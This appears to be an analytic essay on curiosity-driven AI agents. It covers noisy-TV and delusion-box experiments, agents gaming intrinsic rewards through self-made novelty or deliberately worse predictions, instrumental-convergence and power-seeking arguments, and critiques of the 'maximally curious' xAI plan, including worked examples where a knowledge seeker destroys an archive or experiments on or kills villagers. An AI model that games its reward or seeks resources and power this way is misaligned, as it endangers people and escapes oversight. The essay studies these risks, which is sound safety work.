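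Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five world models with different starting weights and different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the models' predictions. The models come to agree about familiar situations, where they have all learned the right answer, and about noise, where they all learn to predict the average. The reward does not depend on the next observation, so the agent can compute it before acting. Plan2Explore (2020) uses this to plan ahead inside its world model. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes it as targeting states with high epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove. But five networks are a small sample of the possible hypotheses, and networks of the same design can agree on a mistake.

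Learning progress is the fall in the world model's error as it trains. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward from pure noise in the long run, because the error stops falling. But the designer has to estimate a small difference between two noisy measurements of that error, and the estimate covers only what the agent is currently looking at.

A television that shows one random bit per step illustrates the differences. Suppose a world model predicts the average of the bits so far, and each member of an ensemble predicts the average of its own random resample of those bits. The table gives the expected reward for the next bit. The units differ between rows, so only their rates of decline can be compared.

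| Reward | After 10 bits | After 100 bits | After 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.275 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.023 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Fall in squared error | 0.0023 | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 |
| Exact information gain | 0.058 bits | 0.0070 bits | 0.0007 bits |

Prediction error never drops below 0.25, so the television stays attractive forever. The other rewards fade.

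### A maze with a television

In 2018, Burda and colleagues ran the closest early experiment to a delusion box. They had tried prediction-error curiosity in dozens of games and simulations without seeing noise trap an agent, so they built an environment to provoke the problem.

The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze, and the goal was in the farthest room. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. With only a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, it never found the goal. With prediction error as an additional reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

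They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", but they show the slowdown only in learning curves, without a figure. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained long enough. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the result. For example, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) write in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent learned to switch channels forever.

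Burda and colleagues tested two networks for describing images, and the television slowed learning with both. One network had random, untrained weights. The other had learned to infer, from two consecutive images, which action the agent had taken. This second kind of network tends to ignore anything the agent cannot affect, so it should filter out a television that changes by itself. But the remote control defeats this filter by making the picture depend on the agent's action. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) also point this out in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*.

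The agent in this maze had less control over what it saw than Ring and Orseau's agents. It could decide when the picture changed but not what appeared, and it could turn away and see the rest of the maze. The experiment therefore tested whether a neural agent is attracted to noise it can trigger. It did not test what the agent would do if it could choose what the pictures showed.

Savinov and colleagues found similar behaviour without setting a trap. Their agents explored randomly generated mazes using a simulator's standard actions, one of which fired a weapon. The prediction-error agent "learns to entertain itself by firing until it runs out of ammunition". In a maze without task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, while an agent with no curiosity reward scored 191. Removing the fire action raised its score only to 87. Savinov and colleagues suspect from videos that it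 then stayed near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

To fix this, they reward only observations that a second network estimates are more than a few steps away from anything the agent remembers from the current episode. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so firing earns no reward, and the agent's score rose to 475. This rule blocks quick self-stimulation, but an agent that spent many steps rearranging furniture into a new pattern could still collect the reward.

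### Separating noise from ignorance

Methods have improved since 2018. Pathak and colleagues repeated the television experiment with ensemble disagreement, which performed about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it, though they too report the results only as curves.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train the world model to estimate how noisy each outcome is, and subtract that estimate from the squared error to get the reward. The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which takes time to learn. In a simple test by Hou and colleagues, where one handwritten digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one, the reward took about 400 steps to fade to zero.

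Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, took about 150. Its reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the world model's current squared error, and $g$ is a second network that predicts what this figure would have been before the latest round of training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality sets only a minimum. It allows a large reward for an observation that carries little information. The proof also assumes bell-shaped noise of constant size.

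One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley. An extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of possible situations that each agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
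| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. The 6-point lead over the ensemble under noise is less than one standard error, and the ensemble explored more without noise. There is much stronger evidence that both methods resist noise better than prediction error does.

In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, an agent saw a random photograph whenever it did nothing. The learning-progress agent visited 1,340 positions, more than any rival. Hou and colleagues also added idle actions that showed random photographs to several Atari games. In Space Invaders, their agent's score fell by 3.9 per cent, while the method that had done best on the unmodified game lost its entire score.

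In all these tests, the agent could turn the distraction on. The car test is closer to a delusion box than the 2018 maze, because the noise replaced the whole observation. But the agent could not choose the numbers or photographs, and their random order gave it nothing to learn. An agent that resists such noise might not resist a box that displays learnable patterns of the agent's own choosing.

### Novelty the agent makes itself

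Suppose a delusion box can display any repeating 20-bit pattern, about a million in all, and the policy chooses which one. When a new pattern appears, the world model's predictions start out poor and then improve, and an ensemble's predictions disagree and then converge. Once the reward for that pattern fades, the policy can select another. The agent can keep earning reward this way whether the reward is based on prediction error, disagreement or learning progress, although it learns nothing about the world outside the box.

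If the world model received the policy's choice as an input, it might learn which pattern follows each choice, and the reward would then end. It could not learn this for programs too complicated for it to imitate.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, ran an experiment with no outside world at all. The agent observed only its own actions. Its reward compared two predictors of its future behaviour, one frozen at the present moment and one that kept learning:

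$$\sum_k \left( \delta_k^2(\text{frozen}) - \delta_k^2(\text{learning}) \right)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is a predictor's error at future step $k$. The sum is high when the agent's behaviour is learnable but not yet learned, so it is a form of learning progress.

A policy made of several linear layers sustained this reward. Its actions formed a shifting wave, which the linear predictor could match over short stretches but had to keep adjusting to follow. Deeper versions of the policy received considerably more reward. A policy with a standard nonlinear design (ReLU) produced actions with no predictable structure, and its reward collapsed.

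A learning system can therefore keep earning a learning-based reward from inputs it produces itself. Lewandowski and colleagues used this self-made novelty to test whether algorithms can keep adapting, and did not present it as a fault. Their agent had nothing else to observe, so the experiment does not show that an agent would prefer its own waves to a real environment. It might, since it can adjust the difficulty of its own patterns to suit its predictor but cannot control the difficulty of the world.

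### Curiosity rewards for language models

A careless designer can end up rewarding a language model for producing improbable text. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, find that several "curiosity" rewards measure the model's own output and ignore the environment's response. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a 2025 method, adds a bonus for perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. An entropy-seeking agent would make the same mistake if it scored its own actions as observations.

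A language model rewarded for novel output has complete control over the source of novelty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can inflate its novelty score by generating incoherent text, and notes that no shared benchmark compares the five intrinsic-reward methods it reviews. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output can help a search but argue that it does not improve the model's knowledge of its environment.

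Other systems use rewards that depend on real outcomes. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises them after seeing results. Prediction error worked best as its reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to guide its search. This change is close to information gain. Because people supply the datasets, the system cannot invent the evidence.

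Amayuelas and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which Elmoznino and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a model that learns only from the text in its context window. The method worked only when the policy's actions did not change the environment, a condition that a delusion box violates.

In *What You Think is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text to write a prediction of what it would see next. Their method, GLANCE, adds a reward for the mismatch between this prediction and the next image. Across five kinds of task, including puzzles, navigation and control of a robot arm, GLANCE raised the overall score from 0.81 to 0.86 when the agent also received detailed feedback, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when it received little.

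None of the five tasks contained a deliberate distraction, but in one the agent wrote code for a picture, so it determined the image itself. Its score on that task rose from 0.78 to 0.81 with detailed feedback. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the agent had only two turns per picture and also earned a reward for matching a target.

### Can an agent gain by predicting badly?

When a reward depends on an agent's own predictions, the agent can also raise it by making those predictions worse. GLANCE creates this incentive. One stage of training reduces the prediction error by adjusting the visual part of the model and a small projector network that translates written predictions into image descriptions. The next stage trains the whole model, including the part that writes the predictions, on a reward that increases with the error. A vague or false prediction could therefore earn more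 reward than an accurate one.

In the version of GLANCE with detailed feedback, a separate language model also rewards accurate predictions, which counters the incentive to predict badly. The version with little feedback lacks this safeguard, yet its task performance still improved. That improvement does not show whether the model sometimes predicted badly to gain reward, so this failure has been argued for but not observed in GLANCE.

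Li and colleagues showed that making a predictor worse can restore the curiosity reward it produces. Their predictor, a projector, learned so quickly that the reward faded early, which they call "curiosity drain". So they reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stopped changing. The error jumped after each reset, and task success then increased. They chose these resets themselves, but an agent that could trigger them would have a reason to do so whenever its reward ran low.

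In most other methods, the policy cannot directly alter the world model's weights, but it chooses the experience that the model trains on. Suppose a world model is too small to remember two rooms at once. An agent that moves back and forth between them relearns each room on every visit and is rewarded for learning progress each time. The reward never subtracts what the model has forgotten about the other room, so the agent gains reward from forgetting, just like an agent that keeps erasing its memory. Training on stored experience from both rooms, as Hou and colleagues do, should weaken this effect, though a small enough network would still forget.

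Burda and colleagues make the related argument that a poor learning algorithm or an inadequate model can trap an agent just as noise does, though they did not observe this in their games. The closest observed case is Lewandowski and colleagues' wave-making agent, whose policy learned to keep its predictor from ever catching up.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that could expose these failures. The designer measures how well the agent predicts unseen responses from the environment before and after it explores, then compares its improvement with that of a control agent that did not receive the observations. An agent that had spent its time on patterns of its own making would improve no more than the control.

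## Would a pure knowledge seeker gather resources and power?

Orseau gave the 2011 agent the goal of exploring its world entirely. In a large world, that takes instruments, energy, transport and time, each of which lets the agent run more experiments. None of them appears in its utility function, so it would seek them only as means to knowledge.

### Means that suit almost any goal

Bostrom (2012) gives the general argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

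According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), such agents would get information by "trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". Spying would be a means to another goal for most agents, but for a knowledge seeker it comes close to being the goal itself.

Burda and colleagues saw one of these tendencies in their curious game-playing agents. They removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying only changed what the agents saw next. The agents still avoided it, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. This was their only reason to stay alive, and an agent that expected to learn something from dying would not have it.

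Bostrom also argues that a harmless-sounding intellectual goal can require unlimited resources. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to take over as much matter as it could, since more hardware produces more decimals. In a similar thought experiment, the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

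Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a mathematician and an AI model have found a proof, and that a computer has checked it. The proof took far less than a solar system's resources. But an agent of the kind Bostrom describes might keep gathering resources even after it had the answer. In one of his examples, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them and then keeps acquiring resources to check its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain and it has no other goal to pursue.

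Both thought experiments are about calculation, but an ideal knowledge seeker already has unlimited computing power. It gives the correct next digit of pi a probability of 1, so it learns nothing from seeing that digit. It would want telescopes but not a data centre. An agent with limited computing power would want both, because it needs hardware to work out what its observations imply. If it sought epiplexity, every extra computer would also give it more simulations to study.

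### Look now or build a lens?

Suppose a room contains a long hidden string, and an ordinary look reveals one bit per step. The agent can instead spend two steps building a lens, during which it learns nothing, and then read four bits per step. If the string never ends and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the two plans are worth

$$\text{look at once: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{build first: } \frac{4\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

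The agent therefore builds the lens if $4\gamma^2 > 1$, that is, if its discount factor is above 1/2. With a factor of 0.9, looking immediately is worth 10 bits and building first is worth 32.4. With a factor of 1/2 or less, the agent has no reason to build, however long the string is, because the benefit comes too late.

The amount left to learn matters too. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9. Its last column gives the highest risk of destruction at which the agent would still build the lens, if building it could destroy the agent.

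| Bits left to read | Value of looking at once | Value of building first | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.43 | does not build |
| 6 | 4.69 | 4.70 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 8.78 | 13.27 | 34% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 30.07 | 67% |

The agent could read the last three bits of the string in about the time it takes to build the lens, but with a hundred bits left, it would accept a two-in-three chance of being destroyed.

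Instruments can also help build better instruments. Suppose each building step doubles the number of bits the agent can read per look, starting from one. If the string has a million bits, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 builds for 18 steps and then reads the whole string in four looks. If the string never ends, the agent has no best plan, because one more building step always increases the discounted total of bits it reads.

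The 2011 agent would fare worse, because Ring and Orseau had it count only what it will know at a date that moves forward with every step. If the date is 10 steps away and the string is endless, the agent can do no better than build for eight steps and look for two, which yields 512 bits. After the first step, the date is again 10 steps away, so the best plan again starts with building. The agent therefore keeps improving its instruments and never reads anything. The same horizon let the agent postpone looking in the three-bit room, but there it was indifferent about when to look, whereas here it strictly prefers to postpone.

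### What can one prove about power?

The lens example assumes that we know the agent's goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what follows if we don't. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can reach, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can reach a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other.

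He compares two situations, A and B, using four definitions of "more power".

| A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others, once one relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
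| A extends B's range in every direction, once one relabels the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

We know a knowledge seeker's utility function, so it is not a random agent, but the reason for the result in the top row still applies to it. If A offers everything B does, the best plan in A is at least as good as the best plan in B, whatever the agent wants.

Tarsney applies this to survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains. A surviving agent could presumably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, so surviving never leaves it with fewer options. He says the case for money, energy and computing power is weaker because it assumes they help with every possible end.

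For information, the argument is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published in the 1960s, which states that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, o]\big] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

The left-hand side is the value of seeing $o$ before choosing an action, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing without seeing it. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because the agent could ignore $o$ and do what it would have done without it.

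Bostrom notes that by this measure, information that will never change any decision is worth nothing. He adds that the usual model assumes that agents do not value knowledge for its own sake. A knowledge seeker does, and it can also use what it learns to find more. Suppose one of two sealed rooms contains a sign with 256 equally likely readings, the other is empty, and the agent has time to open only one. Opening either room tells it which one holds the sign, which is 1 bit, and half the time it also reads the sign, which is 8 more, so it expects to learn 5 bits. If it is first given a map showing which room holds the sign, it learns all 9. The map contains only 1 bit, but it adds 4 bits to what the agent expects to learn.

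### Where the proofs stop

Tarsney claims only limited predictive power for his results. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the definitions in the table often don't rank either resulting situation above the other. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of random agents.

His proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out, for a utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, for a utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So unless we know which outcomes an agent likes, we can't say which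 option gives it more power in any sense that predicts its choice.

Knowledge seekers differ in the same way. Suppose an agent in a deterministic world can read 3 bits safely, or go on an expedition that yields 300 bits if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent whose utility is the number of bits it gains will go if the chance of success is above 1 per cent. The 2011 utility starts at −1, reaches −1/8 after 3 bits and never exceeds zero. An agent with that utility will go only if the chance is above 7/8. A designer who wanted a less ambitious knowledge seeker could therefore start by choosing a utility with an upper limit.

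Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easiest to predict in agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any other position for an agent that maximises expected utility. He expects the general argument to be much less informative in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

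This part of Tarsney's argument needs adjusting for a knowledge seeker. Tarsney gives each outcome a fixed utility, but the value of an observation to a knowledge seeker depends on how well the agent could predict it. So complete control over its own observations, which the delusion box offers, is worth nothing to the agent. It would still want the power to go anywhere and open anything.

Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that neither the leading informal defence of instrumental convergence nor the formal theorems establish a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. His main formal target is the approach of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. His objections apply less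 strongly to knowledge seekers, because much of the difficulty comes from predicting agents whose goals are unknown. We know a knowledge seeker's goal, so we can calculate how much it would value a particular instrument, as in the lens example. But we can't learn from this calculation whether a real system trained to be curious would have the same goal.

### Is curiosity itself a drive for power?

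In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the stronger claim that universal agents seek power both for the reward it brings and as a direct result of curiosity. They base this on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow, maximized over the ways of choosing actions. An agent that can reliably bring about any of 16 states has an empowerment of 4 bits.

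Empowerment and information gain are both measured in bits, but an agent can have either without the other. An agent that fully understands a panel of four switches gets 4 bits of empowerment from it but learns nothing by using it. An agent that can only watch through a window may learn a great deal without gaining any control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes motives such as curiosity as depending on the agent's trajectory, because they compare new information with what the agent has already learned. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do from its current state.

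An agent that maximised empowerment, measured as control over its observations, could have a strong reason to delude itself. A delusion box that can display any of 16 symbols provides 4 bits of empowerment at every step, even if the agent learns nothing about the inner environment.

Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that approximates AIXI by learning to predict its own actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$, and they add a term that pushes this mixture towards the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They then derive an equation that, with the sum over steps left out, reads

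$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{I} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the empowerment and $\mathcal{E}$ is a variational estimate that never exceeds it. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence falls to zero, so $\mathcal{E}$ rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent that improves its policy also maximises its empowerment, and so seeks situations that keep many options open.

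The conclusion does not follow, because $\mathcal{E}$ can rise while $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same. Suppose the agent is in a room where it can bring about four different states, so $\mathcal{I}$ is 2 bits. If the divergence starts at 1.5 bits, $\mathcal{E}$ starts at 0.5 bits and rises to 2 as the agent learns. The estimate has become accurate, but the agent can still bring about only four states. Even if a workshop next door offered 6 bits of empowerment, nothing in this process would move the agent there.

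The agent would choose the workshop for its empowerment only if the quantity it maximises included $\mathcal{I}$. It selects actions using only expected reward and the term that compares the two policies. If the small room gives a reward of 1 per step and the workshop gives 0.9, AIXI stays in the small room. A Self-AIXI agent that has learned to act like AIXI also stays there, and it has zero divergence and very little control.

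The derivation also has a problem at an earlier step. Calculating empowerment requires the probability of the agent's actions given what happened afterwards, but Hayashi and Takahashi use the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action given what happened before it. The resulting quantity measures how much the agent's actions depend on its observations, whereas empowerment measures how much the results depend on the actions.

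They illustrate their claim with a choice between two regions that give the same short-term reward. One offers many possible actions and partial knowledge, and the other offers fewer actions and less information. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region with more control. Since that region also offers more information, the example doesn't distinguish seeking power from seeking knowledge. A knowledge seeker would leave a well-equipped region that it fully understood for one with few resources where it could still learn something.

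The paper presents no experiments, so the claim rests on the derivation. The paper's warning that the danger extends to an AI scientist "pursuing scientific truth purely out of intellectual curiosity" may well be right, but the lens example supports it better than the empowerment argument does. Such a scientist would want laboratories because they produce results, even if it placed no value on control.

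### What would hold it back?

A knowledge seeker stops wanting better instruments once they would reveal too little more, and if its prior has finite entropy, the total it can expect to learn is finite. How soon it reaches that point depends on what counts as knowledge under its model class. The 2011 agent's class contains only deterministic environments, so the exact position of every star helps distinguish one environment from another. With so many such facts to learn, the agent would have reason to acquire a great deal of equipment.

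The 2013 information-seeking agent can also consider the hypothesis that stars are scattered at random according to some simple rule. Once it is confident of the rule, it treats the exact positions mostly as noise and gains little by recording them. It would prefer a particle accelerator to a complete map of the galaxy. But it can never be certain that it has found the whole rule, so, like the paperclip maker, it would always have some reason to check again.

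Bostrom also accepts that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily acquire and use resources, and that an agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything. He does not think that discounting the future would eventually stop an agent that was already expanding. Such an agent would place very little present value on resources it would gain in a hundred million years, but it would apply the same discount to the resources it would spend launching a probe at that time.

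A knowledge seeker has a further reason for restraint that a paperclip maker lacks, because destroying something unexplored also destroys what the agent could have learned from it. But the agent weighs this loss against what it could learn by using the materials. Suppose the only parts for the lens are in an archive that holds 5 unread bits, and taking the parts destroys the archive. The lens is ready as soon as the agent takes the parts, and the agent needs it to read an endless string at 4 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the parts at once is worth 40 bits, while reading the archive first, at one bit per step, is worth 27.7. The agent therefore destroys the archive unread.

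The information-seeking agent's caution keeps it out of the inescapable traps that Orseau and colleagues studied, but offers similarly limited protection. The agent will accept a large risk to get an instrument that would greatly increase what it could learn, as the 67 per cent figure in the table shows.

Two agents can read the same string without depriving each other of anything, but they can't both burn the same fuel. Tarsney notes that agents don't always compete for power, though they tend to when they want different things and won't defer to each other. A knowledge seeker might trade or ask permission if the owners of an archive would otherwise lock it out, but it loses that reason to cooperate once it is strong enough to open the archive itself.

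A knowledge seeker is therefore most likely to gather resources if it gives weight to the distant future, still has a lot to learn that requires equipment, and can get that equipment easily. If it values bits without an upper limit, it is more willing to take risks to get them, and if its computing power is limited, it also needs hardware. None of this applies in the three-bit room, so the agent just makes its three observations.

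### Resisting self-delusion is not the same as being safe

Ring and Orseau write that the knowledge seeker "is interested in every part of its environment". This interest is why it leaves the delusion box off and why it would want access to everything.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* warns that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain "arbitrary 'power'" so that it can interfere with how it receives its reward. A knowledge seeker doesn't have this reason to seize control of its inputs.

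Self-delusion can limit what an agent does to the world. A prediction seeker that has set its delusion box to show only zeros needs nothing more from its surroundings unless something threatens it. It might still build defences, as Bostrom would expect, but it has no reason to build instruments to observe the world. The knowledge seeker still has to learn from the real world, and it may need more resources the more there is left to examine. Even if it never used the delusion box, it could still dismantle a city for parts.

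## Would it preserve people because they are interesting?

A knowledge seeker loses information when it destroys something it has not yet studied, and there is a lot to study in people. Elon Musk has based a plan for safe AI on a similar idea. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would train its models to be "maximally curious" (Fortune, 2023). He expected an AI trying to understand the universe to be on humanity's side, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

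### The case for Musk's view

Musk still held this view in 2026, when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that eliminating humanity would be "much less interesting" than watching it "grow and prosper". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead.

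Patel then said that rocks were the wrong comparison, because an AI could turn the Earth into something more interesting than people. Musk's reply is the strongest part of his case. He argued that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much like the ones the AI already had. The AI would also lose the information people carry and the chance to see what becomes of them.

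On this argument, people only have to provide more information than whatever the AI could build from their share of its resources, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe. That share could be very small. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If an AI learned a billion bits per step by using all of that light, and learned in proportion to the energy it used, the Earth's share would provide about half a bit per step. The AI would learn more by leaving the Earth alone as long as people yielded more than that.

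Musk does not present this as a guarantee. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that he doesn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would value human civilisation as a specimen of evolution, and would probably treat people the way people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. The news site Huxiu published an edited Chinese translation of the interview as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

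### The replies

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days of the launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or keep half of humanity flourishing and the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn enough from them. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

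Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths.

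His other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many goals would produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores jungles and icy moons might be curious in the way Musk hopes, or it might want to be certain of the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that maximal curiosity is about as hard to instil as good values, and would not protect people even if someone managed it.

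Musk proposed curiosity as an alternative to programming morality directly, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use and because he feared that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite. Alexander sympathises with the first worry but sees little evidence for the second. He points out that if training did tend to produce opposites, an AI trained to be curious could just as easily flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop.

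Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He accepts that people are more interesting than rocks, but an AI that maximises something compares people with every possible alternative. If identical robots are dull, the AI can make varied ones. If it keeps people but alters them to be as interesting as possible, they may not enjoy the result. He also thinks Musk confuses observing interesting things with understanding the universe. If an AI's goal is to learn where humanity is going, the easiest way to settle the question is to ensure that humanity has no future.

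Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, disagrees that people must hope an AI will find them worth keeping. He says they could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

### What the formula values

No commercial AI system is a pure knowledge seeker, though Aslanides ran some in small simulated mazes. xAI trains its Grok models to solve problems and answer users' questions, and any curiosity they have is mixed with many other goals. The formal theory is therefore useful for testing Musk's argument, but not for predicting how Grok or any other current product will behave.

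The theory answers some of the objections. Suppose a village holds 20 bits of unknown facts about its inhabitants, so that about a million different villages are possible. If an agent burned the village down, the village's future would be easy to predict, but all million possibilities would remain equally likely. A prediction seeker would make humanity go "nowhere" for the sake of an easy answer, but an information-seeking agent has no reason to, because it would gain no information.

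Alexander also suggests that a curious AI might replace people with random noise, or grow a trillion human fingers if fingerprints turned out to be our least predictable feature. An entropy-seeking agent might well do this. If a villager chooses unpredictably between two options at each step, the agent gets 1 bit of Shannon utility per step from watching, compared with 4 bits from the 16-symbol television. The information-seeking agent would lose interest in fingerprints once it knew how they form.

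His fruit-fly objection still holds, though, because information gain measures what the agent doesn't yet know about a thing and gives no value to the thing itself. Suppose the agent can learn 12 of the village's 20 bits by watching daily life, at one per step, and the other 8 appear only if someone interferes. Experiments that harm the villagers reveal all 20 bits, at four per step. The agent could also spend one step building a scanner that reads all 20 bits at once but kills the villagers.

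| Plan | Bits learned | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 | Value with a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the villagers | 12 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| Experiment on them | 20 | 16.4 | 19.6 |
| Build the scanner and record them | 20 | 18.0 | 19.8 |

Scanning scores highest under the formula, and observation scores lowest by a wide margin. A more patient agent is almost indifferent between experimenting and scanning, but observation still scores lower because watching never reveals the last 8 bits.

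These numbers are invented, but the advantage of experiments over observation is general. An agent that can experiment can also choose just to watch, so its best plan is worth at least as much as that of an agent that can only watch, and often more. Suppose villagers with many friends live longer, either because friendship protects their health or because healthy people make more friends. If both hypotheses predict exactly the same daily life, the agent can't learn which is true by watching. If it isolates half the villagers at random, as with Alexander's control group, the hypotheses predict different results, and the experiment can yield up to 1 bit. The formula subtracts nothing for the harm to the villagers.

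The formula doesn't reward harm either. If a harmless scanner worked just as quickly, the agent would be indifferent between the two machines. But once it had the recording, it would also be indifferent to whether the villagers went on living, so any use it had for their land or materials would determine whether it let them live.

### How long would people stay interesting?

Musk would presumably reply that humanity is still developing, so a recording made today would miss what comes next. Whether that matters to a knowledge seeker depends on why it can't predict what people will do. If it doesn't yet understand how people work, it can learn by watching them, though it will learn less as its understanding improves. If it understands them fully and the rest is chance, the information-seeking agent has nothing more to learn from watching them, as with the television. An ideal agent with a complete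 recording could calculate everything else for itself.

The 2011 agent fits Musk's argument better. Its model class contains only deterministic environments, so every unpredictable event in human history counts as knowledge. But the agent values any other unpredictable process in the same way, and it may get more bits per second from a boiling kettle than from a city.

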